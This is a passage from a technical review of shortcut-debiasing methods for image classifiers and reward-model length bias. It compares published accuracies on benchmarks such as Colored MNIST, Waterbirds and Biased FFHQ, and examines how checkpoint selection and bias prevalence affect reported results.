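When both branches had five layers, how they split the task varied from run to run. One branch averaged 44.9% accuracy on bias-conflicting digits, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The number of parameters had little effect on the digits, where the shallow branch scored between 83.1% and 83.9% whether it had more or fewer parameters than the other branch.

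These scores come from branches that share one loss, so a three-layer network trained alone might not reach 83%. Once the deep branch predicts the label from colour, the shallow branch learns mainly from the exceptions. Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers alone, and it reached 44.8% on conflicting digits at the same share.

Other results don't show a steady effect of depth. After 200 training steps on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the object was 18.7% decodable in ResNet-8, 24.3% in ResNet-32 and 12.9% in ResNet-50. On Biased FFHQ, smaller networks were more biased. Lee and colleagues found that LfF's biased network had an accuracy gap on validation faces of 25 points when it was a ResNet-18, 37 when it had four convolutional layers and 39 when it had three fully connected layers. A shallow network can learn the shapes of digits, but judging age may take details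 that only a larger network can learn. If so, the effect of depth depends on how hard the target is.

### Fully connected or convolutional?

In a fully connected network (also called a multi-layer perceptron), every unit in the first layer receives the whole image, while a convolutional network applies small filters across the image. LfF and feature augmentation were developed on Colored MNIST with fully connected networks, and ReBias with convolutional ones.

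Lee and colleagues compared the fully connected and convolutional networks in 2022 to see which separates debiasing methods more clearly, not which is more biased. They ran nine methods five times each and applied the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the runs and checks whether some methods consistently rank higher. The fully connected network separated the methods more clearly at three of the five bias-conflicting shares, though the differences between methods were statistically significant with both networks at every share. They recommend the fully connected network, partly because it trains faster. They don't give the convolutional accuracies, so we can't tell from their test how much the accuracy gap depends on the choice of network.

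### Do pretrained weights help?

Many researchers start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. This could reduce the accuracy gap, because the network already has features for recognising objects. It could also increase the gap, because ImageNet classifiers favour texture over shape, according to a 2019 study by Geirhos and others that Nam and colleagues cite, and texture is similar to the planted shortcut in Corrupted CIFAR-10.

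Comparisons between papers don't settle whether pretraining makes a difference. At a bias-conflicting share of 5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, *Bias In, Bias Out?* reports an unbiased accuracy of 47.2% for ordinary training from pretrained weights. Lee and colleagues got 39.4% from random weights in their 2021 experiments, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues got 46.9%, apparently also without pretraining. At a share of 0.5%, all three results are between 22% and 23.1%.

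In their 2022 comparison, Lee and colleagues used pretrained weights only for BAR, because it has so few images. At a 1% share, ordinary training reached 64.8% accuracy on bias-conflicting images in BAR, which has six classes, and 37.9% in Waterbirds, which has two. BAR had less than a third as many training images as Waterbirds, so pretraining may well have helped. But the images and tasks also differ. Testing the effect of pretraining properly would require training the same network on the same images with and without pretrained weights.

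### Why does ReBias score 70% in one paper and 22% in another?

ReBias, the debiasing method that Bahng and colleagues proposed, depends on the network more directly. It trains a main network f together with a second network g that looks only at small patches of the image. A small patch is enough to recognise a colour or texture but usually not a digit, so g has to rely on the shortcut. ReBias then pushes f towards features that are statistically independent of g's. The *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction study, worked out the two alternating steps from the original code:

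$$\min_f \; \mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(f, g), \qquad \min_g \; \mathcal{L}(g) - \lambda_g\,\text{HSIC}(f, g)$$

Here 𝓛 is the classification loss, and HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two networks' features depend on each other. The constants λ and λ_g set the weight given to this dependence. In the original experiments on coloured backgrounds, g had an unbiased accuracy of 10.0% at every share, which is what a classifier that uses only colour would get.

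Two later papers, which share several authors, report very different results for ReBias on Colored MNIST. The table gives unbiased accuracy, in per cent.

| Training share | Ordinary, 2021 | ReBias, 2021 | Ordinary, 2022 | ReBias, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.2 | 70.5 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| 1% | 52.1 | 87.4 | 49.9 | 31.0 |
| 2% | 65.9 | 92.9 | 66.8 | 47.0 |
| 5% | 82.2 | 97.0 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

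The accuracy of ordinary training differs by at most about two points between the datasets, so they are probably similar in difficulty. The accuracy of ReBias differs by 49 points at a share of 0.5% and by 56 at 1%. In the 2022 experiments at 0.5%, ReBias scored 12.6% on conflicting digits, which implies about 99.9% on aligned ones. Its accuracy gap was 87 points, compared with 73 for ordinary training, so this debiasing method left the network more biased than ordinary training did.

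The choice of network is the most likely explanation. In 2021, Lee and colleagues linked the high score to BagNet, an architecture that restricts the network to small patches. In 2022, Lee and colleagues used a three-layer fully connected network for Colored MNIST. If g was fully connected too, its input covered whole digits, so it could learn their shapes. Making f independent of g would then no longer specifically steer f away from colour, and could even steer it away from shape.

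Results on faces fit this explanation. In the same 2022 comparison, ReBias with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, had the highest unbiased accuracy of all nine methods on Biased FFHQ at every share. But a convolutional network doesn't guarantee that ReBias helps, since ReBias was slightly worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds at a share of 5%.

Neither paper isolates the effect of the network. The 2021 paper lists a fully connected network for Colored MNIST but does not specify whether ReBias used it, and the 2022 paper still describes ReBias as using small receptive fields. The 2022 paper also used the Align-Conflict score to choose settings and checkpoints. At a 0.5% share, using that score instead of average validation accuracy changed the mean result of the nine methods by about 9 points, so the selection rule could contribute to a 49-point difference but probably does not fully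 explain it.

If ReBias ran on a convolutional network and ordinary training on a fully connected one, part of the high 2021 score may come from convolution rather than debiasing. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, an ordinary convolutional network reached 88.9% on digits with coloured backgrounds at a 1% share, close to the 87.4% for ReBias on coloured strokes. Running both methods on both kinds of network, with the same image files, would show how much the method and the network each contribute.

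### The same share in different papers

Benchmarks with the same name and the same bias-conflicting share can still differ in difficulty. On Colored MNIST with a 1% share, Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured an unbiased accuracy of 59.4% for ordinary training, while the three earlier papers that used coloured strokes reported between 49.9% and 52.1%. At 0.5%, Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured 43.7%, while the earlier papers reported about 35%.

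They attribute the difference to generating a new dataset for each run, where earlier researchers changed only the network's starting weights. New datasets should make results vary more between runs, but their standard deviation at 1% was only 0.4 points. A nine-point difference in the average more likely comes from something that stayed the same across their runs, such as the network or the training settings.

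The difference affects how methods compare. Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose a method that gives more weight to images that a biased network gets wrong. At a 1% share, it reached 80.0% on their data, while feature augmentation reached 76.3%. Feature augmentation looks slightly better if its score is taken from the 2021 paper that introduced it, which reported 81.7%, even though ordinary training scored lower in that paper than in theirs.

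## Can bias-conflicting accuracy rise without the shortcut being removed?

Bias-conflicting accuracy can rise without the shortcut being removed. In a two-class task, it can reach 100% if the classifier uses the shortcut in reverse. For example, a Biased FFHQ classifier could use only gender, labeling every woman old and every man young. It would get every bias-conflicting face right and every bias-aligned face wrong. It would have learned nothing about age, and would depend on gender just as much as a classifier that labels every woman young and every man old.

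### How far does answering the opposite get a classifier?

The trick pays much less with more classes. If a classifier sees a red digit and knows only that the answer isn't 0, nine digits remain, so it gets one bias-conflicting image in nine right, or 11.1%. More generally, take any classifier that uses only the bias attribute, and test it on an unbiased test set with C classes and C bias values. Its two accuracies are tied together:

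$$\text{conflicting} = \frac{1 - \text{aligned}}{C - 1}$$

A classifier that ignores the target and predicts only from the bias attribute always has an unbiased accuracy of 1/C, where C is the number of classes, because every bias value appears equally often with every class. An unbiased accuracy clearly above chance therefore shows that a classifier has learned something about the target. A conflicting accuracy above chance doesn't show this in a two-class task, where a classifier can gain a point on conflicting images for each point it loses on aligned ones. On Biased FFHQ, a classifier that ignores age could in principle reach a conflicting accuracy of 60%, which is close to many published scores, while getting 40% of aligned faces right. It is therefore risky to report only the conflicting accuracy on two-class datasets, as many papers do for Biased FFHQ.

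Having ten classes prevents a network from scoring well on bias-conflicting images by using colour alone, but it could still use colour together with shape. A network could read every digit's shape correctly but never answer with the digit that goes with the colour. It would score 100% on conflicting images, 0% on aligned ones and 90% on an unbiased test set, where colour would still decide a tenth of its answers.

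Reweighting can push a network to reverse the shortcut. Suppose 20% of the training faces are bias-conflicting and each counts 40 times as much as a bias-aligned face. The conflicting faces then carry 91% of the total weight. Gender again strongly predicts age, but with the association reversed, so the network can lower its loss by learning to classify women as old.

Seo and colleagues selected CelebA photographs so that smiling correlated with being female and young, then trained classifiers to recognise smiles. On test images with the same correlations, ordinary training scored 96.6%, LfF 62.2%, and BiasEnsemble, which builds on LfF, 38.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so BiasEnsemble probably learned to use the shortcut in reverse, predicting the opposite of what gender and age suggested. Even so, its worst-group accuracy was only 34.8%, compared with 46.9% for ordinary training.

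### What does debiasing cost on aligned images?

LfF's results on Biased FFHQ in *BiaSwap* show how much aligned accuracy can fall when conflicting accuracy rises. In the figures that Li and colleagues reprinted in 2022, LfF scored 55.6% on conflicting faces, 4.6 points more than ordinary training. But its aligned accuracy was nearly 39 points lower, so the mean of the two accuracies fell from 74.8% to 57.7%.

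Li and colleagues also measured both accuracies on Colored MNIST. They ran LfF from its official code but couldn't reproduce the published scores. They compared it with their own method, DebiAN, which trains two networks in turn, a discoverer and a classifier. The discoverer splits the images of each class into two groups so that the classifier's average confidence in the correct label differs as much as possible between them. The classifier then trains with each image weighted by 1 + W, where W is the discoverer's probability that the image belongs to the group with the lower confidence. Each entry below gives aligned accuracy, then conflicting accuracy, in per cent.

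| Training share | Ordinary | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100.0 / 7.9 | 54.1 / 57.1 | 100.0 / 24.8 |
| 1% | 100.0 / 18.7 | 62.0 / 67.2 | 99.9 / 43.3 |
| 2% | 99.8 / 39.2 | 73.1 / 78.2 | 99.8 / 55.5 |
| 5% | 99.6 / 71.0 | 71.7 / 82.4 | 99.7 / 73.0 |

LfF's aligned accuracy at a 0.5% share is lower than the 62.5% that the original figures imply. The trade-off is worst at a 5% share, where LfF gained 11 points on conflicting digits and lost 28 on aligned ones. DebiAN lost almost nothing on aligned digits but gained much less on conflicting ones, probably because its weights lie between 1 and 2. An aligned image therefore always keeps at least half the weight of a conflicting one, whereas LfF's weights can fall close to zero.

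With coloured backgrounds, LfF was 8 to 18 points more accurate on conflicting digits than on aligned ones. At a 0.5% share, it scored 61.4% on conflicting digits and 43.0% on aligned ones. A network that ignored colour would score about the same on both, so the LfF network apparently still used colour, but as evidence against the matching digit.

Which method looks better depends on how the two accuracies are averaged. Li and colleagues take the plain mean, by which DebiAN beats LfF at every share (86.4% to 77.0% at 5%). On an unbiased test set, where aligned digits make up a tenth of the total, LfF would beat DebiAN at every share (81.3% to 75.7% at 5%).

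### Is the loss a real trade-off?

In the learning curves that Nam and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, LfF reached only about 60% accuracy on aligned images from Corrupted CIFAR-10. A reviewer asked in 2020 whether a method has to lose accuracy on aligned images to do well on conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues replied that they didn't see a true trade-off. They argued that LfF did about equally well on both kinds of image, and that its lower aligned accuracy came from "not utilizing a (delusional) spurious correlation".

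This is a reasonable account of the digits. An ordinary network gets nearly every aligned digit right because it can use the colour, while a network that ignores colour has to recognise the shape. Nam and colleagues describe LfF as scoring about 80% on both aligned and conflicting digits, which is consistent with ignoring colour. An ordinary network trained on unbiased digits reaches 96.4%, so LfF had learned the shapes less well.

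The account doesn't fit the results on photographs. At a share of 1% on the weather-and-quality version, their figures imply that LfF scored 57.8% on aligned images and 39.6% on conflicting ones. Aligned accuracy was 41 points below the 99.0% from ordinary training, but it was still 18 points above conflicting accuracy, so LfF had lost much of the shortcut's benefit without removing the shortcut.

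Conflicting accuracy can rise with little loss of aligned accuracy. On CelebA with hair colour as the target, LfF raised conflicting accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2% and lost only about a point of aligned accuracy. One likely reason is that CelebA contains thousands of women who aren't blond, so the network has many conflicting images to learn from. With heavy make-up as the target, LfF gained 11.7 points on conflicting images and lost 3.3 on aligned ones, while Group DRO gained 16.5 and lost 10.7.

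The hair-colour result may also depend on how Nam and colleagues measured it. According to Li and colleagues, Nam and colleagues reported accuracy on the validation set after 50 epochs, and other users had trouble reproducing it. Li and colleagues instead chose the epoch with the best validation accuracy and measured accuracy on the test set. LfF then raised the average over the four groups from 79.8% to 80.9%, compared with the original rise from 70.3% to 84.2%.

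### The same exchange in reward models

Outside image classification, a similar problem affects reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can use the scores to train it. Many reward models favour long responses even when they aren't better. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested corrections for this bias on pairs of responses, where the reward model has to pick the better one. A pair is bias-aligned if the better response is longer and bias-conflicting if it is shorter. With only two options, a reward model can score well on conflicting pairs by preferring short responses.

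One existing correction for length bias subtracts a penalty from a reward model's score for every character. Another uses regression to estimate how much of each score comes from length and subtracts that part. When each was applied to two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, three of the four combinations lowered accuracy on bias-aligned pairs in RewardBench by 1.7 or 1.8 points and raised it on bias-conflicting pairs by between 1.7 and 8 points. The fourth, the regression correction on GRM, raised bias-aligned accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered bias-conflicting accuracy by 1.0.

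The regression correction had a much larger effect on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a reward model. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the more elaborately styled response was the worse one, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when it was the better one. The mean of the two rose only from 69.1% to 69.9%, so the 30-point gain on bias-conflicting pairs was almost entirely offset by the loss on bias-aligned pairs.

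Shinoda and colleagues' method finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length and four other style features, then sets them to their median values. On RewardBench, it raised FsfairX's accuracy by 0.1 points on both aligned and conflicting pairs. The percentages are consistent with sets of 885 and 1,210 pairs, so each gain amounts to a single pair. The method avoided the trade-off between aligned and conflicting accuracy here, but left the bias almost unchanged.

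Length corrections can also affect language models trained with the scores. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to train a version of Llama 3, adding the length penalty lowered its win rate against another model's responses from 47.5% to 40.2% but raised its length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%. As with the digits, which method looks better depends on which score a paper reports.

### How the choice of checkpoint changes the score

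A network's two accuracies change throughout training, so researchers must choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to test. Seo and colleagues compared two rules for choosing on datasets with no bias-conflicting training images. The first was to choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a validation set, a random fifth of the training data. The second, which they attribute to earlier papers, was to choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. The second rule gives researchers information they wouldn't have in practice, and it inflates the score because they choose and evaluate the checkpoint on the same images.

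Nine methods were run three times each. Besides those already described, the table includes SoftCon, which uses contrastive learning; SelecMix, which blends pairs of images; and BiasAdv, which creates new training images with adversarial attacks. Each entry gives the aligned accuracy, then the conflicting accuracy. "Validation" and "conflicting" are the two selection rules.

| Method | Waterbirds: validation | Waterbirds: conflicting | Dogs and Cats: validation | Dogs and Cats: conflicting | Biased FFHQ: validation | Biased FFHQ: conflicting |
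|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 / 21.7 | 93.7 / 34.2 | 97.3 / 20.0 | 93.5 / 25.8 | 99.3 / 38.0 | 97.0 / 44.0 |
| LfF | 83.5 / 39.9 | 63.6 / 71.6 | 83.5 / 30.4 | 59.8 / 54.4 | 97.9 / 39.5 | 67.9 / 46.8 |
| BiasEnsemble | 48.4 / 63.1 | 38.2 / 75.0 | 71.6 / 40.1 | 39.0 / 74.9 | 90.5 / 34.2 | 67.3 / 49.5 |
| SoftCon | 95.0 / 25.7 | 94.1 / 33.0 | 97.8 / 23.6 | 85.7 / 33.1 | 99.3 / 39.4 | 92.9 / 43.5 |
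| DeNetDM | 94.8 / 21.7 | 93.4 / 33.3 | 95.4 / 17.0 | 93.9 / 23.0 | 99.1 / 49.1 | 98.3 / 62.8 |
| Feature augmentation | 90.5 / 38.0 | 51.7 / 72.4 | 91.2 / 23.8 | 73.4 / 46.0 | 98.0 / 35.1 | 91.7 / 44.5 |
| SelecMix | 84.2 / 54.7 | 27.9 / 83.7 | 72.3 / 32.4 | 29.0 / 81.0 | 92.2 / 39.2 | 62.7 / 57.5 |
| BiasAdv | 94.0 / 23.6 | 90.1 / 39.1 | 95.1 / 15.4 | 88.3 / 25.9 | 99.1 / 40.7 | 87.8 / 48.5 |
| BiasEdit | 91.5 / 58.3 | 83.1 / 69.0 | 96.9 / 59.0 | 94.4 / 69.0 | 98.9 / 62.5 | 97.3 / 71.3 |

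SelecMix comes close to full inversion. On Waterbirds, it scored 54.66% on conflicting images and 84.22% on aligned ones under the validation rule, but 83.71% and 27.94% under the conflicting rule. A classifier that used only the background and scored 83.7% on conflicting images would score 16.3% on aligned ones, only about 12 points below SelecMix. Under the conflicting rule, SelecMix ranks first of the nine methods by conflicting accuracy and last by the mean of the two accuracies on both Waterbirds and Dogs and Cats.

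On Dogs and Cats, changing the checkpoint-selection rule raised LfF's conflicting accuracy by 24.1 points and lowered its aligned accuracy by almost as much, 23.7 points. This is likely because the network's reliance on fur colour varies during training, and the conflicting rule picks the checkpoint where the network most favours the opposite of the answer fur colour suggests.

But the conflicting rule doesn't always select an inverted network. On Biased FFHQ, switching from the validation rule to the conflicting rule raised DeNetDM's conflicting accuracy from 49.1% to 62.8% and lowered aligned accuracy by less than a point. The validation rule missed this checkpoint because the validation set has no conflicting images. A network can score 100% on that set by relying only on gender, so learning age can't raise its score.

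Colored MNIST is the extreme case. Ordinary training scored 99.96% on aligned digits under both rules, and changing the rule raised its accuracy on conflicting digits only from 0.56% to 0.98%, so no checkpoint had learned much about shape. None of the seven debiasing methods other than BiasEdit got above 9.8% on conflicting digits under either rule, which is slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. SelecMix reached 9.8% only at a checkpoint where its aligned accuracy had dropped to 78.4%.

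These low scores are expected when the training set has no conflicting images. If every 0 is red, the images and labels alone don't determine whether the label 0 refers to the round shape or the colour. A method needs some other basis for favouring shape, which BiasEdit gets from its vision-language model and image editor.

The edited images help beyond making the training set larger. When Seo and colleagues subsampled the edited dataset to the size of the original, the mean of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.3 points on three datasets and by 4.9 points on Dogs and Cats. When they generated new images from text descriptions instead of editing existing ones, the mean for Biased FFHQ was 62.0%, below the 68.6% from ordinary training. They suggest that generated images lose details the descriptions leave out, such as pose and camera angle.

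BiasEdit leaves much of the shortcut in place on photographs. Under the validation rule, it raised conflicting accuracy by 24 to 39 points over ordinary training on the three datasets in the table, but its accuracy gap was still 33 points on Waterbirds, 36 on Biased FFHQ and 38 on Dogs and Cats.

The checkpoint selection rule also matters when some training images are conflicting. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting training images, feature augmentation scored 25.2% on conflicting digits under the validation rule and 72.5% under the conflicting rule. Its aligned accuracy fell from 97.1% to 88.5%, so most of the improvement came from a checkpoint that recognised shapes better. Papers that used different rules could therefore report conflicting accuracies more than 40 points apart for the same method.

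On Biased FFHQ with a share of 5%, under the conflicting rule, BiasEnsemble scores 84.9% on conflicting faces and 69.6% on aligned faces, while ordinary training scores 80.8% and 98.7%. A paper that reported only the conflicting scores would show a gain of about four points and omit a loss of about 29 points on the aligned faces, which are the other half of the test set.

### Choosing with the Align-Conflict score

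In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that the papers introducing ReBias, LfF and feature augmentation didn't specify how checkpoints and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) were chosen. They proposed choosing both by the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy on the validation set. Choosing by this score would rule out SelecMix's inverted checkpoint on Waterbirds. Calculated from the test accuracies, the score is 41.9% for that checkpoint and 66.3% for the one chosen by the validation rule.

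They tuned nine methods twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by the Align-Conflict score. The table gives the methods' mean bias-conflicting accuracy in per cent.

| Training share | Colored MNIST: average | Align-Conflict | Biased FFHQ: average | Align-Conflict | Waterbirds: average | Align-Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 33.3 | 52.1 |
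| 1% | 39.5 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 36.1 | 54.8 |
| 2% | 58.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 34.4 | 54.9 |
| 5% | 79.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 79.1 | 42.8 | 61.1 |
| 20% | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 65.1 | 69.9 |

The score helped most on Waterbirds, where it raised conflicting accuracy by 18 to 21 points at every share up to 5%. At a share of 0.5%, conflicting accuracy rose by 18.8 points while the implied aligned accuracy fell by 7.6, from 88.2% to 80.7%, so the improvement wasn't just an exchange between the two groups. On Biased FFHQ, the score made little difference at the lowest share, perhaps because the validation set had only ten conflicting faces.

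To calculate the score, someone has to label every validation image as aligned or conflicting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say it takes far less work than labelling the training set, which researchers would have to do to build a validation set with equal numbers of both. An unbalanced validation set also leaves more of the scarce conflicting images for training. Still, when 0.5% of the images in Biased FFHQ are conflicting, researchers have to label 2,000 faces to find ten conflicting ones. If the validation set has no conflicting images, as in the experiments by Seo and colleagues, the score can't be calculated unless researchers edit some images to create them.

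Labels on the validation set also weaken the claim that a method works without knowing the bias. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected in 2020 that researchers who evaluate design choices against a known bias inevitably adapt their method to it. Nam and colleagues replied that they had taken most of LfF's settings from ordinary training, without considering the bias, and the constant q = 0.7 from the paper that introduced the loss. This answers the objection for the settings but not for the choice of checkpoint.

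### What would show that the shortcut is gone?

A paper that claims to have removed a shortcut should report the aligned and conflicting accuracies of the same checkpoint. It should also explain how the researchers chose that checkpoint and the hyperparameters, including whether they used bias labels or test images. Readers could then spot an inverted network like SelecMix's on Waterbirds. Even equal accuracies don't prove that a network ignores the bias attribute, because using the attribute could help on some images and hurt on others.

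A more direct test is to change only the bias attribute of each test image and count how often the prediction changes. For a two-class task, the two accuracies set limits on the result. Suppose each aligned image has a conflicting twin with the same target, such as the same bird on the other background. If a is the aligned accuracy and c the conflicting accuracy, the fraction f of pairs on which the prediction changes must satisfy

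$$|a - c| \;\le\; f \;\le\; \min(a + c,\; 2 - a - c)$$

The prediction changes exactly when the network gets one twin right and the other wrong. The lower limit applies when all these changes go in the same direction, and the upper limit applies when the network gets both twins right in as few pairs as possible. If both accuracies are 70%, the accuracy gap is zero, but the bias attribute could change the prediction on 0% to 60% of pairs. If both are 95%, it can change the prediction on at most 10%. Equal accuracies are therefore much stronger evidence against reliance on the shortcut when they are high.

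If both halves of the Waterbirds test set show the same birds, the background would change SelecMix's answer for between 30% and 61% of them at the checkpoint that the validation rule chose. The checkpoint with the best conflicting accuracy scored 29 points higher on conflicting images, yet the background would change its answer for between 56% and 88% of the birds. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the equality-of-opportunity ratio comes closest to testing for this, but it also uses only the accuracies of whole groups, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

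Researchers can run the swap test easily when they have the script that planted the bias, because they can recolour the same digit or paste the same bird onto another background. Changing the corruption on a photograph isolates the bias less well, since some corruptions make the object harder to recognise. Changing the bias attribute of a face requires an image editor, which may change other features too. When Seo and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 80 edited photographs of doctors and nurses, the average scores out of five were 4.1 for making the intended change and 4.3 for preserving everything else. Some changed predictions would therefore come from flaws in the editing.

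A swap test also covers only the attribute the researchers change. On Multi-Color MNIST, for example, LfF stopped relying on the left colour but switched to the right one. When Li and colleagues set the bias-conflicting share for the left colour to 0.5%, LfF reduced the accuracy gap for that colour from 95 points to less than one. A test that changed only the left colour would probably miss the reliance on the right colour.

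## Do planted biases resemble the ones found in natural data?

In Colored MNIST, every colour is associated with a digit, so every image either follows that association or breaks it. Correlations in natural data often involve only some of the examples. In COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, skateboards tend to appear with men, but most photographs contain no skateboard. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard benchmarks misrepresent natural biases in this respect, and that methods developed on them can do harm on other data.

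### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues measure bias separately for each value of the bias attribute, such as each colour. The magnitude for a value a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the labels in the whole dataset and the labels among examples with that value:

$$\text{magnitude}(a) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

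Prevalence is the fraction of examples that carry any value with a magnitude above a threshold θ:

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{a\,:\,\text{magnitude}(a) > \theta} P(a)$$

Here is an invented dataset of 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels:

| Background | Cows | Camels | Share of cows | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.51 |
| Field | 330 | 270 | 55% | 0.005 |
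| Road | 160 | 140 | 53% | 0.002 |

The magnitude for the desert is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51. At a threshold of 0.1, only the desert counts as biased, so the prevalence is 100/1,000, or 0.10. In a two-class benchmark with equal classes and a bias-conflicting share of 5%, both bias values have a magnitude of 0.83, so the prevalence is 1.

Simpler measures can show a bias where none exists, and the comparison with the whole dataset corrects this. If 95% of photographs contain no skateboard, about 95% of photographs of women contain none even when gender and skateboards are unrelated. The conditional entropy that Nam and colleagues used can instead miss a bias. If 80% of all animals are cows but only 20% of those in the desert are, the label is equally uncertain in both cases, even though cows are much less common in the desert. The new measure is infinite whenever a class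 never occurs with a bias value, so it can't rank benchmarks that have no conflicting images.

At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence of bias is 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the standard benchmarks. COMPAS is a table of risk scores that a commercial algorithm gave to convicted criminals, and the bias attribute is race. The magnitude of bias is also lower in the natural datasets.

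### Images that are neither aligned nor conflicting

In the invented dataset, the 90 camels in the desert are bias-aligned and the 10 cows there are bias-conflicting. The other 900 photographs are bias-neutral, because their backgrounds are almost useless for predicting the animal. The usual split has no category for them, since it assumes that the shortcut clearly predicts a label for every example.

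A rule such as "camel in the desert, cow everywhere else" would put every photograph in one of the two groups. But it would count 410 camels in fields and on roads as conflicting, although those backgrounds do little to make a classifier label them cows. This would raise the bias-conflicting share from 1% to 42%.

Even the 1% figure is misleading if read as it would be for Colored MNIST, where the other 99% of images are aligned and a network can classify them by colour alone. A network has to learn what cows and camels look like to classify the 900 neutral photographs in this dataset.

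### Why might high prevalence be unusual?

Kuang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for two classes and two bias values. Suppose a fraction q of examples has the first bias value, and that this value raises the probability of its matching class by d₁. Because the probabilities must average out over the dataset, the second value raises the probability of the other class by

$$d_2 = \frac{q}{1-q}\, d_1$$

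Suppose that 1,000 photographed people are half men and half women, and that 80 of the men and none of the women have skateboards. Seeing a skateboard raises the probability that a person is a man from 50% to 100%. Of the 920 people without skateboards, 500 are women, so seeing no skateboard raises the probability that a person is a woman from 50% to only about 54%.

Both values can be strongly biased only if the two attributes divide the data in nearly the same proportions. Even then, a very uneven division leaves the common value almost unbiased. If 100 of 10,000 photographs have the rare bias value, 100 belong to the rare class, and 90 have both, then the rare value has a magnitude of 2.2 and the common value has a magnitude of 0.014. The standard synthetic benchmarks avoid both problems because their makers use classes of equal size and equally common bias values.

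The argument sets a tight limit only for nearly perfect shortcuts. In the proof, the threshold is a fraction of the largest possible increase in probability, which is a different scale from the 0.1 used for COCO. On the proof's scale, with equally sized classes, the first bias value must cover between 47% and 53% of examples at a threshold of 0.9, but can cover anywhere from 9% to 91% at 0.1. This explains why a near-perfect shortcut rarely covers a whole natural dataset, but a weaker bias could still do so.

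### LfF when the bias is weak or rare

Kuang and colleagues tested existing methods by training them on three versions each of Colored MNIST (here with coloured backgrounds) and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The standard version ties all ten bias values to classes, and 2% of its images are bias-conflicting. The "low magnitude, low prevalence" version also ties all ten, but 50% of its images are bias-conflicting. The "high magnitude, low prevalence" version ties only one value to a class, and 2% of the images with that value are bias-conflicting. The table gives percentage accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, averaged over three runs. The "repaired" columns show results after a change to LfF, described below.

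| Training set | Colored MNIST: ordinary | LfF | LfF, repaired | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary | LfF | LfF, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values, 2% conflicting | 48.5 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 37.1 |
| Ten values, 50% conflicting | 91.1 | 68.4 | 91.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 62.0 |
| One biased value | 85.2 | 58.0 | 90.5 | 55.9 | 47.7 | 54.8 |

LfF was 17 points more accurate than ordinary training on the standard digits, but 23 and 27 points less accurate on the other two versions. On training data with no bias at all, ordinary training reached 94.14% and LfF 70.19%. Across all four training sets, LfF's accuracy on the balanced test set stayed between 63% and 70%, while ordinary training ranged from 53% to 94%. LfF therefore does better on the standard benchmark because ordinary training does so badly there. The reversal continues a pattern seen on Colored MNIST, where ordinary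 training had already overtaken LfF at a 20% share.

The version with one biased colour also shows how much neutral images help. If the ten colours are equally common, only 0.2% of its training images are conflicting, a tenth as many as in the standard version. Yet a model trained on it in the ordinary way was 37 points more accurate on conflicting digits, probably because it could learn digit shapes from the neutral images in the other nine colours.

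The proposed explanation for LfF's failure is that its biased network, which is supposed to learn only the shortcut, learns the digits instead when most images are neutral, because the shortcut can't classify those images. The biased network's loss on neutral images then falls, so LfF gives them low weights. For example, a neutral 7 with a loss of 0.05 on the biased network and 0.30 on the debiased network gets a weight of 0.05/0.35, or 0.14. The debiased network therefore learns little from the images that are most useful for learning shape. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights on the version with one biased colour and found that neutral images did receive low ones.

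Their fix, Debias in Destruction, hides the target from the biased network. It cuts that network's input images into patches and shuffles them, which scrambles the shape of a digit but leaves its background colour. The debiased network receives intact images. For text, the method shuffles the words.

On the unbiased digits, the repair raised LfF's accuracy from 70.19% to 93.18%, close to ordinary training. The repair worked less well on unbiased photographs, where accuracy rose from 52.04% to 57.29% but ordinary training reached 67.91%. Shuffling doesn't fully hide a frog or a truck, because texture and colour remain. Patch size also mattered on photographs with one biased corruption, where LfF's average accuracy rose from 54% to 63% with one patch size but stayed between 53% and 56% with the other three.

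When the bias was weak or rare, the repaired method did no better than ordinary training, except on bias-conflicting digits in the version with one biased colour. It mostly undid the harm from LfF. The method also requires knowing which features define the target and how to destroy them while preserving the shortcut, which is easier for digits than for medical scans.

### How strong is the evidence?

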